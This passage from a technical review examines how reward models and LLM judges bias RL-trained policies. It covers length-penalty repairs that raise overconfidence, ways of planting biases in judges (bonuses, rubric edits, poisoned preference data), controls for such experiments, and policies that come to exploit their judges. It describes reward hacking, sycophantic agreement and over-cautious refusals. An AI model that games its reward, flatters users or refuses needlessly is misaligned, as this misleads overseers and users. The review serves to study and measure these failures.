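At the highest penalty, the policy's stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 0.25 to 0.41. Someone who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

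The results at penalty 8 are statistically significant, but the accuracy figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. "Stated confidence" here means the probability that the model gave for its own trivia answers, not confident wording in ordinary advice. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change. They consider this likely because reward models tend to penalise hedging, and a length penalty discourages it too.

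A penalty of 8 was also much larger than needed to neutralise the bias. Training without a penalty lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, while training with the highest penalty left them 22 tokens shorter than at the start. The middle penalty came closest to holding length constant, and its changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an excessive length penalty can cause substitution, but weaker evidence that a well-matched one would.

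Features other than confidence might also change. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. The remaining reward hacking consisted of over-cautious refusals, but nobody measured whether the penalty had increased these refusals.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues examined whether it is linked to length in 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't. This suggests that a judge repaired to favour shorter answers could also encourage agreement. But the data are observational,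 and the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable link to length. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the penalty experiment.

### Two published repairs, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested calibration and the probe method on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. This is a rough substitute for training policies that needs less compute.

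Calibration looked successful only when answers from all the general prompts were pooled. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in the pooled answers, but rose slightly within individual prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12. In the smallest of the newer reward models, the correlation within prompts went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild bias toward longer answers became a stronger bias against them.

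The two measures can disagree because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. The calibration curve treats this difference between prompts as length bias and corrects for it. But differences between prompts don't affect which answer a reward model picks for a single prompt, so the correction can introduce a new bias into that choice. The same problem could arise in GRPO training.

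With calibration, two of the five reward models chose slightly worse answers to the general prompts, two chose slightly better ones, and one showed no clear change. On school mathematics, the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better, improving four of the five models' choices on the general prompts, but it made the Allen Institute model's choices worse. Some of the researchers had developed the probe, and they used a single untuned setting for calibration, so the comparison may favour the probe. They did not measure confidence or other features in the chosen answers, so the failures could be substitution or overcorrection.

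The same gap runs through the published research. Of 30 works on reducing bias that the researchers surveyed, none reported enough to establish successful removal:

- Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting, counting the two retested here.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not check a stated list of other unwanted features.
- Thirteen did not measure or isolate the repair's effect on the policy's quality.

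None of the 30 measured confidence in a trained policy's answers. Many of these repairs may have worked, but an experimenter cannot assume a judge is neutral just because its developers used a published method.

### How a neutralised judge can imitate a planted bias

None of these studies corrected a judge's existing biases and then planted a new one, so what follows about planting experiments is an inference. If correcting a judge's length bias can make a policy more confident, that added confidence could look exactly like the effect of a planted preference for confidence.

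Suppose an experimenter removes a judge's length bias, plants a bonus for confident wording, and trains a policy. The invented figures below show the share of the policy's answers that sound confident, along with the results of two other possible runs.

| Judge used in training | Confident answers |
|---|---|
| Original, no plant | 40% |
| Neutralised, no plant | 55% |
| Neutralised, with plant | 85% |

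Someone who compared the last run with the original judge's run would attribute 45 percentage points to the plant, but the repair caused 15 of those and the plant caused only 30.

The problem remains even if the plant is unrelated to confidence. A policy trained against a judge with a planted liking for a closing phrase might still become overconfident because of the length repair. An auditor who then reported a confidence bias would have found a real effect, but neither the description of the plant nor the baseline for the original judge would include it.

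Leaving the judge alone is therefore safer for most experiments. It needs only two kinds of run, with and without the planted bias, and the natural biases are the same in both. A neutralised judge needs those two plus a run with the original judge, to show what neutralising changed. The extra work makes sense mainly when a natural bias is so strong that it would hide the planted one.

### Checks for a neutralised judge

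The most important check is to train a policy against the neutralised judge with no planted bias, because any substitution caused by the neutralising should appear there too. A first test that needs less compute is to have the original and neutralised judges each choose the best of many answers and compare their choices.

The experimenter should measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in each policy's answers, the three features that Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking. The experimenter should also measure quality without relying on the judge, for example by using known correct answers. If quality falls, repeating the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction can help explain why. If a weaker correction gives better quality than none, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful.

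Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the four cases in their proof differ only in the starting policy. A repair that works with a Llama policy may fail with a Qwen policy whose long answers differ from Llama's.

The experimenter should also compare the spread of the judge's scores before and after the repair. If the repair halves the score differences between answers, a planted bonus of 0.3 points becomes twice as large relative to those differences. The experimenter would not see this in ranking accuracy, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the answers in the same order.

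These checks cover only the features someone measures, and averages can hide changes that cancel out, such as more confidence on some topics and less on others. The automated search described earlier found that the Skywork reward model in the length-penalty experiment also favours invented details, but nobody measured whether the penalty made them more common.

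## Choosing the planted preference and adding it to the judge

An experimenter who leaves the base judge's natural biases in place still has to choose a preference to plant and a way to add it. The experimenter can add a separate bonus to the judge's score, put an instruction in the judge's rubric, or alter the training data for a reward model. The method affects how exactly the experimenter knows what the planted judge rewards.

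### A separately recorded bonus

With a recorded bonus, the base judge scores each answer as before. A separate check then tests whether the answer has the planted feature, and a program adds α points if it does. The experimenter stores the base score and the bonus for every answer.

A program can reliably find a fixed phrase, but deciding whether an answer praises itself requires a language model, whose errors become part of the planted preference. Suppose the model wrongly detects self-praise in 2% of short answers and 10% of long ones. With α at 0.5, the experimenter then accidentally plants a small length bias that gives long answers an average of 0.04 points more than short ones, close to the 0.05 points for padding in the example baseline.

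The size of the bonus is also exact only in points, because standard GRPO rescales scores before using them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of two answers, scores of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71, and so do scores of 0 and 2.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns the bonus and the base scores are all equal. After rescaling, that answer gets about 2.5, whatever the value of α. If the base scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2, raising α from 0.3 to 1 less than doubles the answer's average rescaled score, from roughly 1.2 to 2.2. With α at 0.5, the average is roughly 1.6.

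Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found an extreme case when training agents on multi-step tasks with a small bonus for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the difference between scores, and the rescaling cancelled its weight. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave training signals of similar size, and all three runs collapsed. Judges' scores rarely tie as completely as the scores of failed tasks, so the cancellation would usually be partial with a planted judge.

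Lowering α may therefore not produce a milder bias. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the policy often maximises it regardless of the weights. A reward for a closing phrase is among the easiest to earn.

### An instruction in the judge's rubric

The experimenter can instead add a criterion such as "the answer sounds confident" to the judge's rubric. This is closer to a real flaw because a single model produces a single score that already includes the bias. The experimenter knows the criterion's wording and weight but has to measure how the judge applies it.

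If the judge reports the weighted share of criteria met, adding a criterion makes the original ones count for less, even if the judge applies the new one perfectly. For example, an answer that earns 6 of 10 possible points scores 0.60. After the experimenter adds a five-point criterion, the same answer scores 0.40 without the planted feature and 0.73 with it. The feature raises the score by 0.33, and each original criterion counts for a third less than before.

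The value of the feature also depends on the rubric's length. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations, each with its own rubric of 2 to 32 criteria. If all criteria had equal weight, one extra criterion would be worth 0.33 points on the shortest rubric and 0.03 on the longest.

Adding a criterion can also change the judge's verdicts on the existing ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on the same answers when the judge sees one criterion at a time and when it sees them all together. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 89% of individual verdicts matched, but only 36% of answers had every verdict match. Repeated evaluations agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the difference. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations to a set of science questions also changed verdicts, and Qwen3-32B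 kept all its original ones for only 20% of answers.

In one of their examples, a smaller judge scored an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when it considered that criterion alone, but 2 when it considered two other criteria as well. A planted criterion could shift verdicts on accuracy or completeness in the same way, and that shift wouldn't appear in the description of the planted preference. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, but the planted criterion then works much like a recorded bonus.

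Such shifts can occur even when the judge scores well on a standard benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes rubric edits that preserve a judge's benchmark accuracy while changing its preferences in another domain. The experimenter therefore has to test the judge with the planted preference on prompts like those in the training run.

### Altered training data for a reward model

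An experimenter can plant a bias in a reward model by making a feature more common in the preferred answers of its training pairs. This is the most realistic method, since some natural biases arise from accidental patterns in the same kind of data. But the experimenter controls only the data and has to measure what the model learned from it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted a preference for the prefix "Sure, here is the response:". They first trained a language model on answers, 80% of which had the prefix. Starting from this model, they trained reward models on pairs in which 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected answers had the prefix. For the test, they added it to 30% of answers, regardless of whether people had preferred them. They compared each reward model with a counterpart trained on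 unaltered data.

The standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than its twin on test pairs from the same source as the training data, and 5.8 points less accurate on other benchmarks. CausalRM, the paper's own design for separating quality from irrelevant features, lost 1.7 and 1.1 points. Two other designs lost 8.9 and 4.0 points on the same-source pairs. All four trained on the same altered pairs, so the rates in the data alone do not determine how strong the planted preference becomes.

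In 64% of the altered pairs, only the preferred answer has the prefix, and in 4% only the rejected answer does. A model that fitted these odds perfectly would add ln(64/4), or about 2.8 points, for the prefix, on the scale where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. A real reward model may learn a larger or smaller bonus.

The results also suggest that the plant did more than add a preference for the prefix. If the researchers added prefixes to the test answers independently, only one answer has the prefix in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose that answer would be right half the time in those pairs. The twin was right 70.6% of the time, so following the prefix could lower accuracy by at most about 8.7 points (42% of 20.6). The other 2.7 points must have another cause. The prefix may have predicted the winner so well in training that the model learned less about quality. The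 starting model may also be a cause, because the twins began from an ordinary one. The researchers also gave the twins the ordinary test, so the comparison changes the plant, the starting model and the test at once.

The problem gets harder if the experimenter selects suitable pairs instead of inserting text at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) analyses DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs and uses the same kind of loss as a standard reward model. In the paper's idealised setting, a model comes to rely on an irrelevant feature because it is more common in the winning answers or because it occurs together with features that do make answers better. An experimenter who selects pairs in which the longer answer won will probably get winning answers that also cover more, and the reward model will learn from both differences.

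| Route | Known exactly | Needs measuring | Main unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded bonus | Base score and bonus for every answer | Errors in the check | Points for anything that triggers the check by mistake |
| Rubric instruction | Wording and weight | Points the feature earns on each prompt | Different verdicts on other criteria |
| Altered training data | How often preferred and rejected answers have the feature | Strength of the learned preference | Worse judgement of quality, or a liking for related features |

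The recorded bonus is the best starting point for separating a planted bias from natural ones because it leaves the base judge unchanged. The other two methods are more useful later, for testing whether a detector that works on a recorded bonus also works on a more realistic flaw.

### The CHERRL experiments

CHERRL, Wang and colleagues' test environment, uses a recorded bonus for the planted feature. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B, the base judge, scores each answer against the task's rubric. A second copy, with a different prompt, returns 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the base judge's score plus α times the second copy's output. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the planted feature is worth half of the base judge's full scale.

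The researchers planted one preference per run, using either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The four preferences were for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a special format. The details varied with the task. For example, the word preference favoured "empower" and similar terms on VerInstruct, and closings such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. Six of the eight combinations of preference and task led to hacking.

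To date the start of hacking, Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities at each training step and averaged both over five steps:

- The reward gap is the average difference between the combined score and the base score.
- Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring answers that match a text pattern for the planted feature. An answer counts as high-scoring if its combined score is at least 0.99.

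They combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both quantities reached their thresholds. The onset is the most common of these 12 steps, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest.

| Planted preference | Task | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
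| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Special format | VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The gap threshold is probably harder to meet than the prevalence threshold. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers earn the bonus. The prevalence threshold is easier because the bonus itself helps answers count as high-scoring. An answer with the feature needs a base score of only 0.49, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 10% of answers have the feature, half of all answers score at least 0.49 and 5% score at least 0.99. If the feature is unrelated to the base score, 53% of the high-scoring answers will have it.

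Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers from four of the runs to check whether people could see the shortcuts. They didn't know which training step each answer came from, and all five agreed on 85 of the answers. This agreement supports the claim that the features became visible in the answers, but it can't show whether the bonus caused them.

### Whether the odds ratio predicts discovery

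The last column of the table shows how strongly each planted feature was associated with success in the first 60 training steps. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its base score was above 0.5, then divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. They conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the ratio is higher, because training on the task then also reinforces the feature.

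The six runs fit this only loosely. The run with the highest ratio, 1.09, had the third-earliest onset. The rank correlation is −0.83, and with six runs a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The two self-praise runs account for much of the correlation because they have by far the lowest ratios and latest onsets.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with other values of α and report that the relationship held throughout. Their figures contradict this:

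| α | Words, HealthBench: odds ratio, onset | Format, VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 |

At α = 0.3 and α = 1, the policy discovered the lower-ratio preference first. When the ratios are computed from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, this holds at all three values of α.

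The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. A phrase in 1% of answers and a phrase in 40% can have the same ratio, although the policy has far more chances to learn the common one. Lyu and colleagues better predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first when they included how often the policy produced each one.

The ratio is also a poor guide to attribution, because the base judge's scores determine which answers count as successful. If the base judge already favors friendly closings, answers with them will pass the 0.5 threshold more often and the ratio will rise. A high ratio may therefore mean that the planted preference duplicates a bias the judge already had.

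### What changing the bonus did

In the same experiments, raising α from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on VerInstruct. Part of this change may come from how onset is defined. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.08 required 27% of answers to earn the bonus when α was 0.3, but only 8% when α was 1.

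Wang and colleagues found that once hacking had begun, its speed was "virtually invariant" to α. That is true of the format, where prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every value. But for words on HealthBench, hacking was noticeably slower with the smallest bonus. The rise from 20% to 60% took 29 steps at α = 0.3, compared with 18 at α = 0.5 and 20 at α = 1.

The researchers attribute the format's slow spread to its difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. GRPO's rescaling may also help explain why a larger bonus made so little difference, but the experiments don't test this.

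### What the "unbiased" judge can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues checked their base judge, which is "unbiased" only in that it adds no planted bonus, against human scores. Two of them used the judge's rubrics to score answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 points on average.

That result makes large errors unlikely but doesn't rule out natural biases. In the example baseline, all the natural biases are between 0.04 and 0.09 points, small enough to fit within an average error of 0.095. An average absolute error has no direction, so it can't show whether the judge scored long answers too high and short ones too low. The two people may also have shared some of the judge's biases.

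*Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of rubric-based training, uses a stronger judge from a different model family as its reference but still describes it as "not ground truth". Using a different family makes a bias shared by both judges less likely but doesn't rule it out.

CHERRL also includes a run without a plant on each task, which gives a fairer comparison than the model before training:

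| Judge used in training | VerInstruct policy, score on IFBench | HealthBench policy, score on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No plant | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Special format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | 43.2 |

IFBench tests instruction following. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the planted word preference improved by 1.6 points, but it would have improved by 4.6 points without that preference.

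The runs without a plant also help separate losses caused by the plant from losses caused by training itself. On WritingBench, a test of writing, the HealthBench policy with the word preference fell from 4.5 to 4.0. The policy without a plant fell to 4.1, so most of that loss came from training on medical questions. Planting a preference for self-praise lowered the score further, to 3.3. Each setting had only one run, so small differences could be chance.

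For the runs without a planted preference, Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores, not how often answers contained self-praise or ended with "feel free to ask". These features probably became more common in the planted runs mostly because of the bonus, which was large, but how much the base judge contributed is unknown.

### Rare features and common ones

Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a group is useful for learning a planted preference only if it contains at least one answer with the feature and at least one without. If a share p of answers have the feature, the chance of this in a group of eight is:

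1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

| Answers with the feature before training | Useful groups |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

With 64 prompts per training step, a feature in 1% of answers gives about five useful groups per step. A feature in 0.1% of answers gives about one every two steps. The true number can be lower, because the formula assumes the feature is equally likely on every prompt. For example, if the feature appears in half the answers to one prompt in fifty and in no other answers, it is still in 1% of answers overall, but only 2% of groups will be useful.

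The effects of a planted preference for a rare phrase are easy to attribute. If "may your garden flourish" doesn't affect the base judge's scores but spreads through a policy's answers, the planted preference almost certainly caused it. But the policy may never write the phrase during training, in which case the experiment produces no behaviour for a detector to find.

Length has the opposite problem. Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so the policy can learn a length bonus from the first step. But many judges already reward or penalise length, and length also varies with detail, confidence and structure. The experimenter will certainly see an effect but will struggle to tell how much of it the planted bonus caused.

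A feature found in roughly 5% to 20% of answers is a reasonable compromise if the base judge is close to indifferent to it. Ideally, a program can detect the feature, which should not help with the task and should be mostly unrelated to length or confidence. An unusual but natural transition phrase could meet all these conditions, while confident wording meets few of them.

The experimenter can test a candidate feature before training by sampling answers from the starting policy and counting how often the feature appears. With 2,000 answers, an estimated rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. The sample also shows which other features appear alongside the candidate. Prompting the policy directly for the feature, as Wang and colleagues did, shows whether the policy can produce it reliably.

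If a rare feature is essential, the experimenter can first fine-tune the policy on examples that contain it, much as Yang and colleagues did with their prefix. Every comparison model must then start from the same fine-tuned policy, because otherwise the fine-tuning could account for the difference between them.

Liu and colleagues describe another adjustment, giving an easy reward only when a harder one passes a threshold. With a planted judge, this would mean adding the bonus only to answers with a high enough base score, which would discourage the policy from abandoning the task. But it would also mix the planted and natural biases, since a weak answer could pass the threshold because the base judge rewards its length and then get the bonus too.

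### Checking the planted judge before training

Before training a policy, the experimenter should confirm that the planted judge differs from the base judge on the target feature and on no other measured feature. None of the studies above describes this check in full, so the procedure here is a proposal.

1. Score the counterfactual pairs from the baseline with both judges, using prompts from the training task. For each feature, subtract the base judge's gap from the planted judge's gap.
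2. Score several hundred ordinary answers from the starting policy with both judges. Among answers without the planted feature, the difference between the two scores should be close to zero and unrelated to length, confidence or structure.
3. Score some answers twice with the base judge to see how much its scores vary by chance.

The experimenter should choose the acceptable margin in advance, for example 0.02 points. With that margin, the whole confidence interval for the change in each feature other than the target should lie between −0.02 and +0.02. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because with few pairs it could also include a large change.

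The figures below are invented and continue the earlier baseline, with a 0.30-point bonus for confident wording.

| Feature | Base gap | Planted gap | Change (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording (target) | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.28 (0.27 to 0.29) | Close to the bonus |
| 150 words of padding | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | Fail |
| Numbered list, instructions | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | Pass |
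| Agreement with a user's mistake | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | Fail |

The change for confident wording is slightly below 0.30 because the check misses some confident answers and flags a few hedged ones. Padding fails because longer answers are more likely to contain a confident phrase, and agreement fails because the rewritten answers often agree emphatically. The experimenter could base the bonus on the share of sentences that are confident, instead of on whether the answer contains one, and repeat the test. If agreement still fails, another target would be better.

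With a recorded bonus, the test only measures how often the check finds the feature in each kind of answer, because the base scores are identical. If the check is a simple text search, the experimenter can run it on thousands of answers with almost no compute.

A preference planted through a rubric needs more tests. The study of rubric interference compares a judge's verdicts before and after four changes to the rubric: going from one criterion to the full list, going from a small list to a larger one, reordering the criteria, and adding irrelevant ones. An experimenter can run the same tests on the planted criterion. The experimenter can also give the base judge a dummy criterion that has the same weight as the planted one and that every answer fails. The two rubrics then have the same length and total weight, so any remaining differences in verdicts are more likely to come from the planted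 criterion's content.

If the preference is planted by altering the training data, the experimenter should train the planted reward model and its twin from the same starting model and test both on the same answers. The experimenter can measure the strength of the learned preference with pairs of answers that differ only in the planted feature, which Moya and colleagues call ties. It is better to train several twins with different random seeds, because even reward models trained on identical data can differ. Before comparing the models' scores, the experimenter should put them on a common scale, because the size of a point varies between reward models.

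Spillover can change other features of a policy's answers even when the planted judge passes every test, and it can be detected only in trained policies.

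## Which comparison models to train

In a planting experiment, the main run trains a policy on the planted judge. Each control variant differs from the main run in one respect, so it tests one other explanation for the main policy's behaviour.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to keep everything else the same, although its rewards come from software tests instead of a judge. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, or a much larger, newer set. Both versions used the same tasks, prompts, training settings, number of steps and five random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the prompts.

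*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) compares an untrained model, a model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia answers, and a model trained using GRPO with a reward for agreement. The two trained models differ in both training method and what they were trained to do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding agreement.

### The untrained policy and the base-judge run

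Comparing against the untrained policy requires no extra training run and shows which behaviours existed before training. In Zhang's experiment, the untrained models already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that the original tests later rewarded. The rate of rewarded wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Someone who saw only the trained model could easily have concluded that it had learned to exploit the tests.

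However, a change during training need not come from the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics. In 11 of 12 combinations of policy and judge, the answers sampled during training became more accurate early on. Accuracy also rose when Wang replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers. In the cases Wang examined, the policy was mostly shifting probability toward the answers it was already most likely to give. The same process could make an already common feature, such as confident wording, more common under almost any judge.

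The base-judge run is the most important control because it includes all of this training and leaves out only the plant, as CHERRL's unplanted runs do. If answers grow just as long in the base-judge run, the plant did not cause the growth.

The base-judge run doesn't show whether the judge's preferences or the training itself caused a change. When answers can be checked, another run that rewards only correct answers can help separate the two. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen models on their own verdicts about their mathematics answers, using a format that discouraged reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the rise in acceptance came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

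### Reversed and placebo preferences

A reversed run flips the sign of the planted preference, so if the plant adds 0.30 points for confident wording, the reversed judge adds 0.30 points for hedged wording. If confidence rises in the main run and falls in the reversed run, the policy is responding to the content of the preference. If length also rises in one run and falls in the other, the change in length is probably spillover from confidence.

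The two effects may differ in size. If 30% of answers are confident under the base judge, the plant can raise that share by up to 70 percentage points, but the reversal can lower it by only 30. For a phrase found in 1% of answers, the reversal can lower the share by at most 1 point, which would be hard to detect.

A placebo run tests for effects that any bonus would have by adding a bonus of the same size for an irrelevant feature, such as a particular transition phrase. One such effect is that the base judge's quality scores count for less after GRPO rescales the combined scores, which could lower quality whatever the bonus rewards. The placebo feature should be about as common before training as the target, and it should not affect the base judge's scores.

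Even a placebo can change a policy's behaviour. Zhang cites work by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards greatly improved a model's scores on a mathematics test, because of a bias in how GRPO limits its updates. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for format alone increased a model's reward on chart questions 4.7-fold and its accuracy 1.1-fold. The experimenter therefore also needs the base-judge run to see what the placebo changed.

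### Keeping the plant and changing the judge

Another variant adds the plant to a neutralised judge, to test whether a side effect depends on a natural bias. Suppose answers grow longer with the original planted judge, but not after the experimenter removes the judge's preference for length. Then the plant alone was probably not enough to lengthen them. Like any neutralised judge, this one also needs a run without the plant. The two neutralised-judge runs form a two-by-two design together with the main run and the base-judge run.

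The experimenter can also plant the same bias in a different base judge, which avoids the problems of neutralising. Judges differ enough for this to be informative. Wang trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy against three judges of similar size and measured the share of its wrong answers that scored above a threshold fixed before training. The share rose from 16% to 47% with a Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% with a Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% with an OLMo judge.

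If confidence rises with both planted judges but with neither base judge, the planted bias is the likely cause. If answers grow longer with only one of the planted judges, that judge's own biases probably contributed.

But two judges can share a natural bias, even if they come from different companies. Zhou took one of the trained policies and had judges it had never trained against score its wrong answers. Between the start and end of training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge.

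| Control variant | Difference from the main run | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | No training | The behaviour was already there | Whether the judge or training in general caused a change |
| Base-judge run | No plant | The behaviour would have developed anyway | Which natural bias or training effect caused it |
| Reversed preference | Opposite sign | The direction of the preference doesn't matter | How much each direction changed, without a base-judge run |
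| Placebo | Bonus for an irrelevant feature | Any bonus would have this effect | Effects of the placebo feature itself |
| Neutralised judge with the plant | Weaker natural biases | The plant needs a natural bias to have this effect | Side effects of neutralising |
| Different base judge with the plant | Different natural biases | The result is specific to one judge | Biases that both judges share |

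### Meta's experiment with emphasised and suppressed values

The closest published experiment to this design is Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a judge that rewards an appealing value, such as supportiveness or courtesy, can teach a policy to agree with users when it shouldn't.

The researchers chose 20 values and gave each one two rubrics. The emphasised rubric has instructions to prioritise the value, and the suppressed rubric has instructions to prioritise its opposite. For supportiveness, the emphasised rubric favours answers that "validate their views", while the suppressed one favours "honest, critical assessment". None of the emphasised rubrics mentions sycophancy. The researchers also included a base judge with a value-neutral rubric.

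They then trained 41 copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, one for each rubric. Every run used the same settings and lasted 1,000 steps, with gpt-oss-120b scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested each policy on the same 3,328 messages, where a user makes a claim that is false, disputed or impossible to verify. A separate grader, given notes on the claim's validity but not the training rubric, judged whether the policy had failed to challenge a claim that should have been challenged. In a validation test, the grader agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

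| Rubric used in training | Runs | Inappropriate agreement | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasised | 20 | 39.88% | +1.99 points |
| Neutral | 1 | 37.89% | |
| Suppressed | 20 | 36.93% | −0.96 points |

The emphasised and suppressed policies differ by 2.95 percentage points on average. Judging by the neutral run, the emphasised rubrics appear to account for about two thirds of this gap, and the suppressed rubrics for the rest by reducing agreement. Without the neutral run, a reader might attribute the whole gap to the emphasised rubrics.

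The gap also grew throughout training:

| Training step | Average gap | Pairs with more agreement under the emphasised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points | 14 of 20 |
| 250 | 1.07 points | 20 of 20 |
| 500 | 1.66 points | 20 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points | 20 of 20 |

The pair counts for steps 10 and 500 need care: at step 10 the count comes from a companion 0-to-6 agreement score.

That score runs from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. For step 500, the researchers say only that all 20 values showed the pattern at the later checkpoints. All the policies started from the same model, so a gap that begins near zero and grows steadily is good evidence that the rubrics caused it. The gap was still growing when training ended.

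The paired rubrics show that a judge's instructions can change how often a policy agrees inappropriately, but not how often ordinary rubrics have this effect, because the researchers selected values likely to produce it. Starting from 3,602 candidates, they used a language model to estimate which values would lead a judge to prefer sycophantic answers, then chose 20 of the 50 highest-ranked.

They also repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" reduced it, so emphasising a value does not always make a policy more agreeable.

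The random values are not placebos, however, because many of their rubrics concern agreement directly. For instance, the rubric that suppresses "data responsibility" rewards answers that "go along with the user's perspective". A placebo rubric would have rewarded something unrelated to agreement, such as British spelling.

A judge with a neutral rubric can still be biased. If gpt-oss-120b already favours agreement, that preference could affect all 41 policies, including the neutral one. The researchers do not report how often the untrained Llama model agrees inappropriately, so their results don't show whether training with the neutral rubric raised or lowered that rate.

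The split of the gap into 1.99 and 0.96 points also depends on a single neutral run. Chance differences between runs partly cancel in the two averages of 20, but not in the neutral figure. If the neutral run had come out one point higher by chance, the split would have been 0.99 and 1.96 points, and the suppressed rubrics would have appeared to have the larger effect. The paper's confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty because they reflect variation between test messages, not between training runs.

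### Judges with no planted bias can be exploited too

A base-judge run can produce severe reward hacking of its own. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate the scores of a stronger "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

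Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

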